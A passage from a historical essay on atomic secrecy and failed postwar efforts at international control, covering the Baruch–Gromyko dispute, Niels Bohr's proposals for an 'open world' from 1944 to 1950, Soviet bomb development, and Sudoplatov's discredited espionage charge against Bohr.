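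In 1979 the government tested how far this reached by suing to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing drawings of the inside of a hydrogen bomb. Wilson recounts that Howard Morland, who made the drawings, was a journalist with little training in physics and no security clearance. He had worked from interviews and published sources, including encyclopedia articles. The government eventually dropped the case. By then, its attempt to suppress the drawings had suggested to everyone that they were roughly right.

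The Act also prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with any foreign country, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Churchill had turned Bohr away partly to protect Britain's atomic partnership with America. Less than two years after the Hyde Park note, American law forbade most of what that partnership was supposed to provide.

The Act left some room for international control. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for a committee of the House of Representatives, Wu (1972) points out that any treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the Act. She thinks that civilian control may have reassured other governments, but that the restrictions on information may have made them doubt that America would ever give up its monopoly. Falcone notes in a discussion of Wellerstein's book that the American state had almost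 no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised one (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). Even so, the new category was much easier to create than to remove, and it is still in force.

### War plans without a count of the bombs

Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing how many atomic bombs their own country had. The officers who drew up the first plans for an atomic war against the Soviet Union did not know the number, and Truman received no formal briefing on it until April 1947. By the count Zaidi and Dafoe use, the United States had fewer than 20 bombs that year.

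Secrecy about the size of the stockpile mattered because so much policy depended on the bomb. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Wu records that Bush cited the demobilization in Acheson's committee, arguing that the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so the United States would be the weaker power if it gave up its monopoly in one step. The argument was reasonable, but most of the people who relied on it did not know whether there were enough bombs to offset an army. There was a good case for hiding the number from Moscow, since a small stockpile would deter less if Stalin knew its size, but hiding it from American planners is much harder to justify.

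The same secrecy helped protect Groves's forecast that the Russians would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was buying up uranium ore abroad through a secret Anglo-American trust, and he believed the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own. Few officials knew enough about the trust, or about ore, to challenge him.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the twelve-country United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, and the administration hoped his reputation would give it more freedom to negotiate. According to Wu, he first had to assure the Senate in writing that nothing would be disclosed without safeguards. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report because he feared it would make him a mere "messenger boy". The consultants who had written the report declined to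 work under him.

Baruch kept the consultants' Atomic Development Authority but changed the plan's terms on punishment, the veto and ownership. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded penalties fixed in advance for specific offenses, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed this when they met his team. Lilienthal conceded that their plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security.

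Baruch also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block punishment for atomic violations. He thought there would be little time for debate, because by his estimate a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly.

Removing the veto would have achieved very little. General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, observed that using military force against a great power meant war whether or not that power had vetoed it. But the Soviet Union valued the veto as protection against a Council whose majority usually opposed it, as Shils explained in a contemporary account, *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*. Baruch made removing the veto a central demand even though it was worth little to the United States and the Soviet Union was very unlikely to concede it.

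Baruch's change to the ownership plan attracted less attention. Instead of having the Authority run all the uranium mines, he asked for "dominion" over the ores, left the form of control to local conditions, and wanted as little interference as possible with existing businesses. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as leaving mining and refining to private industry. If they are right, the change weakened the consultants' best idea, because a uranium mine outside the Authority's control would no longer be a "red light".

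### Inspection first or disarmament first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would work on exchanging scientific information and another on how to make sure countries complied. The veto would stay. The two governments therefore disagreed about what should happen first and never settled it.

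The American case began with Baruch's argument that countries had tried renouncing weapons without guarantees before, and had failed. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the Dutch delegate said that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had continued to research both. A ban on atomic bombs would be just as hard to trust, and by complying America would destroy its main advantage over the Soviet army. Baruch said that before a country gives up a winning weapon, it "must have more than words to reassure it". Truman was blunter, writing to Baruch in July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm.

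The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, also thought that inspection was the basic issue and that Gromyko's offer was meant to obscure it. In a telegram of 26 June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946), he suggested offering to discuss controls on all weapons if inspectors could move freely through military establishments and factories. This was close to the open installations that Bohr had proposed, though Smith valued the offer largely because a Soviet refusal would be embarrassing. A State Department official replied that such an offer might only confuse the issue.

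The Soviet case began with the fact that only the United States had atomic bombs, and it was making more. Gromyko asked, in another report preserved by Papers Past, why nations should stockpile such weapons if they all agreed to use atomic energy only for the benefit of mankind. A ban would deal with existing bombs, whereas inspection was directed at bombs that other countries might build later. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign surveyors and plant managers while the United States kept its bombs until the safeguards were working. A commission with a pro-American majority would decide when each stage was complete. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the United States would ever give up its bombs. Shils thought Moscow also had a military reason to keep foreigners out, because it regarded its closed borders as one of its most important defenses.

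Each government had a valid objection to the other's proposal. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could look for a secret Soviet program, and Baruch's would have opened the Soviet Union before the United States gave up anything important. Wu and Shils both note that the Soviet delegates never properly explained what they meant by "destroying" a bomb. A country that took its bombs apart but kept the fissile material could rebuild them. American delegates therefore argued, correctly, that the material mattered more than the weapons. But the ability to rebuild also suggests that the United States could have dismantled some bombs early, as a gesture, without risking very much.

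Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the Soviet case better than Gromyko did. In a letter to Truman of 23 July 1946, he objected that the plan required the Russians to give up their only two bargaining advantages first, by revealing how far their atomic research had got and how much uranium and thorium they had, while the United States kept its bombs, factories, bombers and bases. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb and its air bases were within a thousand miles of their coast. He wanted a treaty with a "definite sequence of events".

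The newspapers printed the letter in September, and two days later Truman, who had other disagreements with Wallace over Russia, demanded Wallace's resignation. Baruch then called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", as quoted in a note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Baruch was partly right, because he had said in June that the Authority's charter should set out the stages or the means of moving between them, so the United States could not have added new conditions along the way. But Wallace was right about the order of the stages, since the survey of raw materials came early and the Americans never said at which stage they would stop making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process partway through while losing little.

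### The vote of December 1946

Secrecy also weakened the technical side of the talks. In the autumn the commission's scientific committee, which included Soviet members, unanimously reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. Most of its information came from the Smyth Report and the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Soviet representative called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the American disclosures were limited and incomplete. He may have been looking for an excuse, but the consultants had warned that disclosing too little would give other governments this reason for distrust.

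A concession on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* quotes the remark. One private conversation is limited evidence, but Gromyko took much the same position in public that month when he said national control was sufficient even for an inventory of the world's uranium deposits.

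Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, which made several delegates who supported his plan uneasy. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, wondered whether different wording on the veto might have won everyone's agreement. At the end of December the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote had no practical effect because the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union vetoed it there in 1948.

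The Soviet position shifted during 1947, though not steadily. In February Gromyko proposed an amendment that seemed to accept international management of atomic plants, but on 5 March he denounced the idea as "thoroughly vicious". In June he offered periodic inspection, with special investigations if inspectors found grounds for suspicion. Shils pointed out that inspectors who normally saw only declared plants would have little chance of coming to suspect any others. In August Gromyko showed some interest in quotas for distributing atomic plants among countries and asked to discuss the points on which the two sides agreed. The majority refused. Shils thought they should have accepted, even though the talks would probably have led nowhere. This seems right, since by then they had little to lose.

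The commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949. The American and Soviet governments described the danger in similar terms, but each insisted that the other accept the greater risk first. Their dispute over inspection is evidence against Bohr's hope that a shared danger would make openness easier to negotiate, even though the American offer came later than he had advised.

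### The Soviet test and the forecasts

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The test ended the American atomic monopoly four years and about three weeks after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe write that it surprised most American intelligence officials and military planners, but several earlier estimates had come close.

| Who made the forecast | When | Time another country would need | Expected date |
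|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years | 1947–1948 |
| Groves | May 1945 | Twenty years | 1965 |
| The Franck group | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the head start | 1948–1949 |
| The Interim Committee | June 1945 | Three to ten years | 1948–1955 |
| Acheson's committee | March 1946 | Probably more than five years, except for Britain and Canada | After March 1951 |

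The scientists estimated most accurately how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Groves was the least accurate by a wide margin, although he knew more about the American plants than almost anyone. He had underestimated both Soviet industry and the Soviet supply of uranium, some of which came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1946, as members of Acheson's committee, Bush and Conant signed a longer estimate than the one they had made in 1944, perhaps because Groves, who was also a member, influenced them.

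The scientists were partly lucky, because their forecasts did not allow for Fuchs. His information helped the Soviet physicists, who based their first bomb closely on the American plutonium design, but they still had to do most of the work themselves. Rindzevičiūtė cites the historian Michael Gordin's finding that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so they had to measure the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details. If Fuchs saved them two years, they would have tested a bomb in 1951 without him, still well within the Interim Committee's range and fourteen years earlier than Groves expected.

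## Bohr's call for full openness, 1948–1950

Bohr's forecast of the Soviet bomb was better than most of the official ones. In October 1947, at his laboratory near Copenhagen, he told McCloy, by then president of the World Bank, that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within sixteen or eighteen months, or by April 1949 at the latest. The Soviet test came about four months after that. Bohr had wanted to see McCloy because he knew that McCloy had served on Acheson's committee. McCloy described the conversation to a State Department aide in January 1948, and the aide's record appears in the U.S. Department of State's *United States National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from 1948.

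Bohr knew many Soviet nuclear physicists and thought them as capable as any in the world. He believed that Americans underestimated Soviet technology because they judged it by their own standards, and so overlooked how much a government could do by concentrating its effort and ignoring waste. He said the Soviet leaders also had a special motive, because the Red Army had seemed invincible after Germany's defeat until the American bomb changed that. He wanted someone to offer the Russians a plan, but gave no details. He thought such an offer could still "get through" to the Russian people.

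The reference to the Russian people was a change from 1944, when Bohr had wanted leaders to talk privately and inform the public later. He now hoped to reach citizens whose government decided what they could read.

### Openness before agreement

Bohr had been unhappy with the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr thought it did not make ending secrecy central enough. American military staff at the United Nations remarked that no military secrets would be left if the plan came into force, so Bohr would have got much of what he wanted from it. But this openness depended on an agreement, which the two sides could not reach.

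Bohr therefore proposed to seek openness first and agreement on atomic control afterwards. He suggested this to American officials on a visit in 1946 and again in 1948, when he gave George Marshall, by then Secretary of State, a memorandum dated 17 May as the basis for talks in Washington in June. In it, Bohr argued that the failure of the atomic negotiations was a reason to make openness itself the main issue. He wanted the United States to offer, at a well-chosen moment, "immediate measures towards openness on a mutual basis". Each country would give the others access to information "of any kind desired" about conditions and developments at home. Governments could then return to the control of atomic energy knowing more about what the others were doing.

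Bohr reasoned that barriers to travel and information had distorted each side's view of the other's motives. Governments that cannot check the facts tend to assume the worst, and they will not sign an agreement that depends on trust. Bohr started with information to try to break the circle in his wartime argument, in which each country had to wait for the others to open first. The approach was sensible in principle, but it asked governments to open up when they trusted one another least.

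The proposal also changed in a way Bohr did not point out. In his wartime memoranda, openness was a concession countries would make in return for a guarantee of common security. The 1948 memorandum, as he published it, contains no separate guarantee, and in 1950 he wrote that only full mutual openness could provide one. A government that opened its arms factories would get to see everyone else's in return. That was a good exchange for the United States, which already published a great deal about itself, but a much worse one for the Soviet Union.

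Bohr wanted the United States to offer information in exchange for openness from other countries, not to publish its secrets unilaterally. He thought it was well placed to make this offer because it had valuable information to give, though he did not say whether this included how to make bombs. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Marshall would have needed Congress's approval or a treaty to promise even the industrial information.

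### If the Soviet Union refused

Bohr told Marshall that the offer would do good whatever the immediate response. It would show that the United States was willing to live with other countries on terms where only conviction and good example counted. It would also appeal to people fighting for human rights and strengthen supporters of international cooperation everywhere. He thought any government that refused would find its position hard to maintain, because it would seem to admit that its cause could not bear examination.

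A Soviet refusal would have done the United States very little harm, which supports this argument. Baruch and Gromyko had each proposed a plan that required the other side to take the greater risk first. Under Bohr's proposal, both sides would open together, and if Moscow declined, the Americans would still have all their secrets.

Bohr's claim that refusing the offer would embarrass a government is less convincing. Soviet citizens would have heard only their own government's account of it. Foreigners would have heard more, but the Soviet government could have given them a respectable reason for refusing, such as that the visitors would be spies. In 1948 this would have been partly true, since anyone who could inspect Soviet military preparations could also choose targets for American bombers.

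American motives were also a problem, because diplomats were already judging offers by what the United States would gain from a Soviet refusal, as Smith had done from Moscow in 1946. In mid-1948 Osborn (1948), the American deputy on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, discussed a General Assembly resolution that would leave the Soviet Union to either negotiate on the basis of the majority's reports or refuse and defy the Assembly. Bohr's offer was different because the Americans would have had to open their own country if the Soviet Union accepted. But Soviet leaders would have found it hard to tell the difference, especially if American officials had adopted the proposal mainly for the benefits of a refusal.

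Bohr had warned in March 1945 that a late approach might look like coercion. A public offer meant to be awkward to refuse is also a mild form of pressure, which the 1948 memorandum does not address.

Marshall had already made a similar offer. In June 1947 he proposed American aid to rebuild Europe, on terms that did not exclude the Soviet Union. Moscow refused and kept its allies out, while sixteen other countries took part. The refusal probably improved America's standing in Western Europe, much as Bohr would have predicted, but it also deepened the division of the continent, which was the opposite of what he wanted. Similarly, an offer of openness might well have won the United States some friends without bringing an agreement with Stalin any closer.

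### Marshall's response

Oppenheimer described Bohr's interview with Marshall as long, thoughtful and grave. Marshall was due to explain American policy at the General Assembly in Paris that autumn. Bohr hoped Marshall would use the occasion to say that the United States was prepared, with proper safeguards and in an open world, to do away with secrets. The State Department gave the idea some attention, and a memorandum to Marshall dated 20 August discussed it, but he did not make the statement in Paris.

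Oppenheimer gave no reason for this. The timing was bad, because the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin in the last week of June. American officials also held a view of the atomic deadlock that left little room for Bohr's proposal. In *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948*, the U.S. Department of State agreed with the British that the underlying issue was much broader than atomic energy and included the Soviet Union's whole attitude to the world community.

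Bohr also thought the problem was much broader than atomic energy. He saw this as a reason to start with the broader problem, while the officials thought it explained why Moscow would not agree to atomic control. If they were right about Soviet attitudes, a demand for much more openness was likely to fail too, but they would have lost little by making the offer to find out.

### The Open Letter of 9 June 1950

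Bohr stayed out of the public debate while he thought the United Nations talks might still succeed. By 1950 he had little reason to wait. The Soviet Union had the bomb, and on 31 January Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. British police arrested Fuchs two days later, which made the American government even less likely to relax secrecy. Soviet delegates were boycotting the Security Council over China's seat. On 9 June, sixteen days before North Korea invaded South Korea, Bohr published his letter to the United Nations, in which he wrote that he had consulted no government about it.

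About half of the letter consists of extracts from the memoranda of 1944, 1945 and 1948. Bohr connected them with an account of his attempts to reach American and British leaders. Aaserud notes that he had until then kept his public and confidential efforts apart. Bohr may have included this history to show that openness was not a Cold War manoeuvre, since he had proposed it to Roosevelt while the Soviet Union was still an ally. It also made the letter long and slow to read, with several pages on what he had asked for in 1944 before readers learned what he was asking for in 1950.

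In the last part, Bohr made his general case for an open world, where people would know about social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, in every country. Nations there would assert themselves only by contributing to the common culture and helping others. He compared nations to citizens, who can work together for the common good only if they know the general conditions in their country. The comparison is incomplete, because citizens also rely on courts and police when someone cheats them. Bohr accepted that the world might eventually need some kind of international authorities, but thought they could not replace openness.

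Bohr also extended the argument beyond physics. Even medical science, he wrote, had "created means of extinguishing life on a terrifying scale", presumably a reference to biological weapons. He gave the subject only a sentence, but it matters a great deal to his case. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan had depended on controlling uranium. Biological weapons need no equivalent raw material that an agency could own, and a laboratory that grows germs for vaccines may look much like one that grows them for weapons. If other sciences were going to produce such weapons, controlling materials would not be a general solution. Openness might be, although a small laboratory would be much harder for inspectors to notice than the plants at Oak Ridge.

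Bohr admitted that his 1948 proposal might appear utopian, and he did not insist on all of it at once. He thought even a joint declaration in favor of an open world would help later negotiations. At the end of the letter, he welcomed any step, from any side, that removed obstacles to information and travel. He also called on individuals as well as governments to demand an open world, after six years of trying to persuade a few statesmen in private.

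### Responses in the West and the Soviet Union

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Manhattan Project scientists, reprinted the letter in its June issue, so it reached the American readers most likely to sympathize. No government took up the proposal. Aaserud judges that Bohr never again came as close to success as he had with Roosevelt in August 1944. The Korean War ended any chance the letter had, since American troops were soon fighting a Soviet ally and Washington was very unlikely to show Moscow its military preparations.

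A Soviet physics journal published Bohr's open letter in 1985, thirty-five years after the original. In his introduction, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, Suvorov (1985) called this its first appearance in Russian. He praised Bohr's alarm about atomic war but called the open world a naive dream. He argued that openness was possible only among socialist countries and was contrary to capitalism, because capitalist firms kept their processes secret even when they made ordinary peacetime goods.

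The concern about industrial secrets is fair, because Bohr wanted every major technical enterprise open to international control but did not explain how firms would protect their inventions. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had expected Americans to resent inspectors partly for this reason.

Suvorov quoted Bohr's remark that those reluctant to take the proposed course would be confessing a lack of confidence in their cause. Bohr meant openness, but Suvorov inserted a note explaining the course as "true international cooperation". He could then reply that the Soviet people were confident in their cause and needed only peace. On this reading, the Soviet Union had not refused anything. Suvorov was writing under Soviet censorship in 1985, so his account is poor evidence of what Stalin's officials thought of the letter in 1950, but it shows how easily a government could avoid the embarrassment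 that Bohr was counting on.

### Why Bohr declined to join other appeals

In March 1950 an international peace movement with Soviet support issued the Stockholm Appeal, which demanded a ban on atomic weapons. The movement's president was Joliot, the French physicist who had declined to join Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939. Some supporters encouraged Bohr to sign the appeal. According to Aaserud, Bohr objected strongly and insisted that any approach had to start from a full exchange of information among nations.

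This followed from what he had told Marshall. If countries banned the bomb before they opened their plants, none could know whether the others were complying. The Appeal also called for strict international control, but like Gromyko's draft treaty of 1946, it made the ban the main demand. A ban that nobody could check would have favored the Soviet Union, which had fewer bombs and a larger army, but Bohr's objection would have held whichever side benefited.

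The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 was a harder case. In it, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Neither man was acting for Moscow. Aaserud writes that Bohr decided in the end not to sign, for the same reason as before.

Bohr's refusal to sign the Manifesto was consistent, though it may have been too strict. He could have signed it and still asked for openness, and his name would have helped it. But he had been saying since 1944 that fear of the weapon was useful only if it led governments to change how they dealt with one another, and a warning without a proposal for openness left out what he cared about most. He also preferred to work in private, and after 1950 he went back to approaching statesmen confidentially, without much success.

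### What openness would have cost the Soviet government

The most serious objection to the proposal of 1948–1950 is that it asked Stalin's government to give up its control over what people read, where they travelled and which foreigners they met, which was one of the things that kept it in power. In an open world, Soviet citizens could have compared their lives with those of people elsewhere, and foreigners could have seen the labour camps.

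In the Open Letter, Bohr acknowledged the difficulty very gently. He wrote that ending the barriers would require "greater modifications in administrative practices" in countries that were building new social structures "in temporary seclusion", and that other countries should be ready to help them through the change. He was blunter in private, writing to Marshall after his 1948 visit that he hardly needed to spell out what it would mean if social conditions in every country were open "for judgment and comparison". Oppenheimer quoted this line to show that Bohr understood the Communists' disdain for telling the truth. Marshall could reasonably have taken it as a hint that openness would weaken the Soviet system, and a Soviet official who saw it would certainly have read it that way.

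The better answer is that an arms race with hydrogen bombs endangered the Soviet government too, so openness might be the smaller risk. Stalin was unlikely to see it that way, because every government shared the danger of a future war, while he alone would have lost control at home, and that loss could have begun immediately. Bohr's phrase "temporary seclusion" suggests another possible answer, that a new state might need closed borders for a while and could give them up as it grew more secure. But the Soviet state was more than thirty years old by then, and it was adding barriers.

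The objection is weaker against Bohr's March 1945 proposal. A government could publish its scientific discoveries and admit inspectors to its factories while still censoring its newspapers. By 1948 he was asking Moscow for much more, and the United States had less to offer because Soviet physicists were about a year away from their own bomb.

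## Could an early approach to Stalin have worked?

Bohr's proposal had its best chance in 1944 and early 1945, when neither Roosevelt nor Churchill would try it. Whether it could have worked depends mostly on what Stalin knew and wanted, and for decades Western historians had little evidence about either. Russian archives have released some relevant papers since the early 1990s, though large gaps remain. The new evidence clears Bohr of a serious charge, but some of it counts against his argument.

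### What Stalin knew and what he did about it

Early in 1942, two years before Bohr met Churchill, Beria told Stalin about British and American plans for a bomb. Stalin started a small program of his own the following winter, with Kurchatov in charge of the science. Kurchatov's reports on the intelligence he received show that he knew in detail what the Americans were doing. In a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), the historian David Holloway offers this as a plainer explanation for Kurchatov's choice of which lines of work to pursue than the intuition that an admiring Soviet biography later credited him with.

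Fuchs was probably Moscow's most useful source. By the summer of 1945 he had passed on a planned date for the first test, 10 July, and had reported that the Americans would use the bomb on Japan if it worked. There were other sources too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) repeats a claim from Soviet intelligence veterans that about ten agents of his caliber worked in the United States and Britain. The veterans had reason to advertise their success, so the number may be too high.

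An official approach would therefore have told Stalin few new facts, but he had done surprisingly little with the ones he had. On 29 September 1944, about ten days after Roosevelt and Churchill initialed the Hyde Park note, Kurchatov wrote to Beria asking for more support. He said that other countries had assembled scientists and engineers to work on the problem on an unprecedented scale, while the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory". According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not understand how much the bomb would matter in international politics even after Fuchs's news of the coming test.

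Hiroshima changed this within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 Stalin put the whole effort under a nine-member Special Committee led by Beria, in a decree that the Wilson Center has published in English. He told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. On 25 January 1946 he met Kurchatov at the Kremlin and told him not to look for the cheapest methods but to work "on a Russian scale". According to Kurchatov's notes, Stalin also said the state could afford to let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars.

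That conversation came a month after Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and two days after Acheson's committee asked its consultants to write a plan. Stalin had committed himself before the Americans had a plan to show him. This fits Bohr's warning that an approach would be much harder once other countries were well advanced in their preparations. The conversation is weaker evidence of how Stalin would have answered in 1944, although his small program already existed then.

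### The cables of late 1946

Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, used cables Stalin and Molotov exchanged in the last three months of 1946, after Baruch and Gromyko had presented their rival plans. Because the cables were private, they are a better guide to Stalin's and Molotov's aims than Soviet speeches.

In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting only a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification itself. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov proposed arms reductions and a ban on atomic weapons to the General Assembly, and the Americans attacked him for leaving out control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin's permission to add a call for permanent control under the Security Council,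 with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate because it would be temporary.

The cables suggest that Molotov added inspection to his proposal because its absence was hurting him in the debate, although the speeches alone might give the impression that the Soviet government was coming round to it. The change served him well, since in December a committee of the Assembly unanimously adopted an arms-reduction resolution that used most of his wording. Holloway warns that the Soviet leaders' close attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted a bomb, and he also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. A reasonable-looking counterproposal helped limit that gain without interfering with his pursuit of a bomb.

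Gromyko, who took part in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", because Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Holloway quotes this as a considered judgment.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

One argument against an early approach was that it might help the Soviet Union build a bomb. The best available test of what disclosure gave away is the Smyth Report, which the American government published on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

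Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Groves supported publishing the report because he wanted to justify the Manhattan Project's cost and set a clear limit on what people could say about the project in public. He also believed, wrongly, that the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Szilard, Lilienthal and Wallace all disliked atomic secrecy, but to discredit the army's management of atomic energy, they complained that the report gave away important information.

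The Soviet secret police arranged a translation and printed 30,000 copies. One copy reached a labor camp, where Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners. The translation was more useful to Kurchatov's group, which in early 1946 was struggling to build its first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Zaidi and Dafoe write that it helped with this work. Readers could learn from the report which methods had worked for the Americans and infer from its omissions which had failed. A government about to spend a fortune on a separation plant would find that valuable even without the engineering details.

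The report left out those details and many exact measurements. It also omitted implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain the chain reaction. Soviet physicists learned about implosion from Fuchs. The report therefore helped them most with producing the material, while Fuchs helped them most with building the weapon.

The first edition of the Smyth Report, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. (Some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction.) Groves had the sentence cut from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they compared the two and put the sentence back. The cut may have drawn their attention to it.

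The Smyth Report probably saved Soviet physicists some time, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the spies, and this counts against the view that publishing is harmless. But the United States published the report without asking for anything in return. Bohr had wanted to start with much less disclosure, in a private conversation that might not even have confirmed that the project existed. Groves gave away more technical information for the sake of public relations and more orderly secrecy than Bohr had asked Roosevelt to give away for an agreement.

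### Terletsky's questions

Terletsky came to Copenhagen three months after the Smyth Report appeared. Beria sent him with an intelligence colonel and an interpreter, on the pretext of looking for equipment the Germans had taken from Soviet laboratories. *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet "Witnesses"* (Zubok, 1994) cites a later interviewer's view that Beria could safely send Terletsky abroad because he knew nothing of the Soviet project. Kurchatov's group had to train him to ask his questions. He carried a letter of introduction from Kapitza, who had written it at Beria's insistence and pointedly did not call Terletsky a friend.

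Bohr was careful when a Copenhagen professor sympathetic to the Soviet Union asked him to meet a Soviet physicist confidentially. He refused any secret meeting and told Danish, British and American intelligence about the physicist's visit in advance. His son Aage, also a physicist, sat in on both conversations.

Most of the 22 questions concerned the production of fissile material. Terletsky asked how the Americans separated uranium-235, whether a reactor could use ordinary water as a moderator, what absorbed neutrons in the control rods, and how often the operators removed plutonium. Bohr answered in general terms. He said that the Americans separated uranium both by diffusion and with huge electromagnetic machines, and that the rods seemed to be cadmium. He had only heard that the operators removed plutonium about once a week. He also said that all working American reactors used graphite,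 but a small heavy-water reactor had in fact been running near Chicago since 1944.

In the same bulletin, Holloway and Yuri Smirnov, a physicist who had worked on Soviet nuclear weapons, agree with Wellerstein that these answers added almost nothing to the Smyth Report. Smirnov notes that "more than 2 neutrons" was slightly more precise than Smyth's range of one to three, but that physicists had published a figure of 2.3 before the war. In a half-page evaluation for Stalin, Kurchatov wrote that the answer about separation had satisfied the physicist who asked the question, and he singled out one theoretical remark for further study. Smirnov thinks even this was politeness, because Beria, who ran the operation, was Kurchatov's superior.

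Two of the questions related to implosion, which the report had omitted. Terletsky asked how often various isotopes, including plutonium-240, split spontaneously, and whether the bomb used compression. Bohr is supposed to have answered that spontaneous fission was too rare to matter and that there was "no need" for compression. The first answer is roughly right for a reactor but badly wrong for a plutonium bomb, and the second is wrong. Los Alamos had turned to implosion in 1944 because of spontaneous fission in plutonium, so a plutonium bomb based on these answers would not have worked.

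Bohr may have meant to mislead his visitors, but the record is too poor to be sure. Terletsky and the interpreter reconstructed his answers from memory. The interpreter did not understand physics, and Terletsky had only a passive knowledge of English. Holloway notes that several physicists, including Aage Bohr, could make little sense of the answer on compression.

Bohr's answers to Terletsky might still have been useful as confirmation. Alexander Feklisov, the Soviet officer who handled Fuchs after the war, believed that the Smyth Report contained disinformation. Zubok dismisses this, but if others in Moscow shared the suspicion, hearing a physicist of Bohr's standing repeat the main points would have helped. But Fuchs's reports were a better check, and the Soviet translation of Smyth was ready for publication before Terletsky met Bohr.

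Beria's report also brought Bohr's plea for international control to Stalin, which Smirnov calls the mission's only genuine success. But this was a very poor test of Bohr's idea, because the plea reached Stalin after Hiroshima, in an intelligence report, and came from a private citizen who could offer him nothing.

### Sudoplatov's charge

In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, whose department had organized the mission, published a memoir, *Special Tasks*, with his son and two American co-authors. He claimed that Bohr, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard had knowingly passed atomic secrets to Moscow. According to the book, the first Soviet reactor was complete by November 1945 but would not start, and when Terletsky showed Bohr a drawing, Bohr pointed to a place on it and said, "That's the trouble spot."

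The reactor that Bohr supposedly rescued did not yet exist. Smirnov reports that Kurchatov's group began preparing the reactor and its building only at the beginning of 1946, and that the reactor started without complications on 25 December that year. Two months after the memoir appeared, Beria's report to Stalin on the mission was found in a Moscow archive. The 16-page report named Sudoplatov as the official who had prepared it. If Bohr had rescued a failed reactor, Sudoplatov would certainly have told Stalin, but the report does not mention it.

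Sudoplatov was 87 and had worked from memory. He had told a version of the story as early as 1982, in a petition asking the Communist Party to clear his name, so his co-authors did not invent it. Zubok points out that Sudoplatov ran the department for only about a year and had a motive to exaggerate because he wanted to restore his reputation. In May 1994 the Russian foreign intelligence service said that espionage had played only a "subsidiary role" in the Soviet bomb, but some of its officers kept telling a journalist that Bohr's advice had helped to start the reactor. The Federation of American Scientists investigated the charges against all four physicists and found them wholly unsubstantiated, and the evidence leaves little doubt that the charge against Bohr was false.

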